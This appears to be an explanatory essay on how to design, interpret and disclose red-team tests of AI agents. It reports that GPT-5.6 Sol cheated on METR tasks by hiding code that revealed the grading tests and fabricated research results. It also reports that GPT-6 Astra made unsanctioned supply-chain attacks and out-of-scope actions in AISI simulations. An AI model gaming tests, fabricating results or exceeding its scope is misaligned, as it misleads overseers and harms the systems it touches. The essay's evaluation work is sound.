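Testers who are told to explore freely may still keep to one kind of risk. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one risk area because it easily produced harmful answers. Crowdsourced testers spent only about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. The shop's testers may likewise spend an afternoon meant for free exploration on more forged receipts, and their notes would show whether they did.

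An undisclosed brief matters most to readers who didn't commission the test, such as an insurer. In their 2026 study of instructions, Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what the testers had to do, and that a test cannot certify the absence of harms left out of its brief. They suggest describing the brief along their thirteen dimensions if the full text is too dangerous to share. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues say that a report should also identify any significant risk areas the testers knowingly didn't test. These omissions are easy to report, and disclosing them helps an attacker less than publishing a list of working attacks would.

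### Checking the repairs, then testing again

The shop should first check the twelve repairs with a targeted brief, repeating each attack and then varying it. OpenAI describes a similar routine for the preview of its GPT-5.6 models. When someone reports a jailbreak (an attack that gets past a model's safeguards), the company reproduces it, works on a fix and tests again.

Passing such a check is weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks. For example, the prompt injection results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) are for known attacks. A good score is evidence that the model resists those attacks, but a fraudster can invent new ones.

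After the repair check, the shop needs a second test with an open brief and new testers, because the first team has probably found most of the flaws its members can easily find. The new testers should work on the repaired agent, since repairs can introduce new flaws. For instance, an agent that now demands a photograph of the damaged parcel may accept a forged one. The shop should withhold the first report from the new testers until they have handed in their findings.

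If the new team succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, half the earlier rate, the difference may be due to the team and its choice of attacks rather than the repairs. Even if both teams made the same kinds of attempts, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time with no real change. To measure the effect of the repairs, the shop can replay the first team's recorded attempts against both versions of the agent, with the same judge. A tester will need to adapt attacks that depend on the agent's replies.

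The open test is useful mainly for the new flaws it finds. If the new team finds a serious flaw of a kind not on the shop's list, the shop should add that kind to the list, fix the flaw and run another open test. If the team searches thoroughly and finds only trivial flaws, the shop has a better reason to launch, but it should still monitor the live agent.

The shop should decide before the test which findings would delay the launch. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues lists questions for anyone planning a red-team exercise. One is what threshold of acceptable risk to set before testing starts. Others are who is responsible for each remedy and how they will measure its effect. A manager who settles these questions only after reading the report, a week before launch, may accept almost any result.

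### Two published accounts

Published accounts of AI testing are harder to judge than the shop's report, because the reader has no contract or brief to check. The developer's account usually appears in a system card, a document about a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Comparing it with an outside tester's account helps the reader see what each result covers.

OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that expert humans and external testers used varied approaches to look for gaps in the safeguards. It also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 chip. That search targeted only one kind of flaw. As R&D World notes, OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

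METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol covers what the model can do rather than how well its safeguards hold. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. The task suite serves as the test brief. METR describes its access in some detail but doesn't state how long it had for testing.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. The result therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

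| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Estimates from the same attempts differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. It also warns that the wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats. A reader who saw only the first row would not know how fragile its precise-looking number is.

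METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion is less independent than the test. METR says that OpenAI's review of the text did not lead it to change any conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

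In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says that it tested the model against jailbreaks found in earlier periods, to check repairs, and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers. It concludes that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Astra's non-refusal rate was therefore about a fifth of Sol's (8.5 percent against 41 percent), but this result covers only attacks that OpenAI selected.

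The security company Irregular tested Astra in collaboration with OpenAI, using three sets of challenges that require a model to attack computer systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one set (38 percent), while Sol solved 34 (15 percent). To judge whether this comparison is fair, a reader should check whether both models had the same tools, time and number of attempts at each challenge.

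Irregular's success rate can't be compared with OpenAI's refusal rate. Both concern cyberattacks, but the first measures how often Astra solves the challenges it attempts, and the second measures how often it declines to help. A model can become better at attacks and also refuse more often, in which case the danger depends largely on how many people get past the refusals.

AISI investigated a different question and got a different result. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that the victim relies on. Astra still took out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases when the task's scope was explicit, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

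OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it acts more as people intend. This could be true overall even though Astra does worse in AISI's simulations. But a buyer who plans to let the model work unattended on a company's software should give AISI's result more weight than the general claim. Irregular's figures don't help here because they come from challenges that tell the model to attack, which can't measure how often it attacks unasked.

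### When a test serves to reassure

In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red-teaming as the answer to every AI safety concern verges on "security theater", which makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They think public discussion of red-teaming has done more to calm regulators than to offer a concrete solution. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six exercises the survey examined, on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often gave no details of their remedies, so outsiders struggled to tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks.

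None of the exercises stopped a release, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a developer who repairs the flaws may have no reason to cancel the release. The missing details are a more serious problem, because without them nobody else can check the repairs. Feffer and colleagues relied on public accounts of exercises from 2023 and earlier, and they acknowledge that companies may use other methods in private.

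Incomplete tests still find real flaws. In every case in the same survey, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. More recent tests have had similar results. AISI reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities when it red-teamed biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, in certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI released fixes within one business day.

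The criticism and the reply are compatible because they concern different uses of a report. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red-teaming as a kind of existence proof, in which one reproducible attack shows that a flaw exists, however narrow the brief. An incomplete test can therefore justify repairing the flaws it found, but it gives little reason to believe there are no others.

A reader should ask what purpose the test was meant to serve. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, add independence or supplement a developer's expertise. A developer who only wanted extra expertise may need only a list of flaws. Confirming a safety claim takes much more evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries, such as auditors'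 extensive use of non-public information. If the furniture shop wants its insurer to rely on the testers' summary, it should attach the brief, the record of hours, the list of exclusions and the results of the second test.
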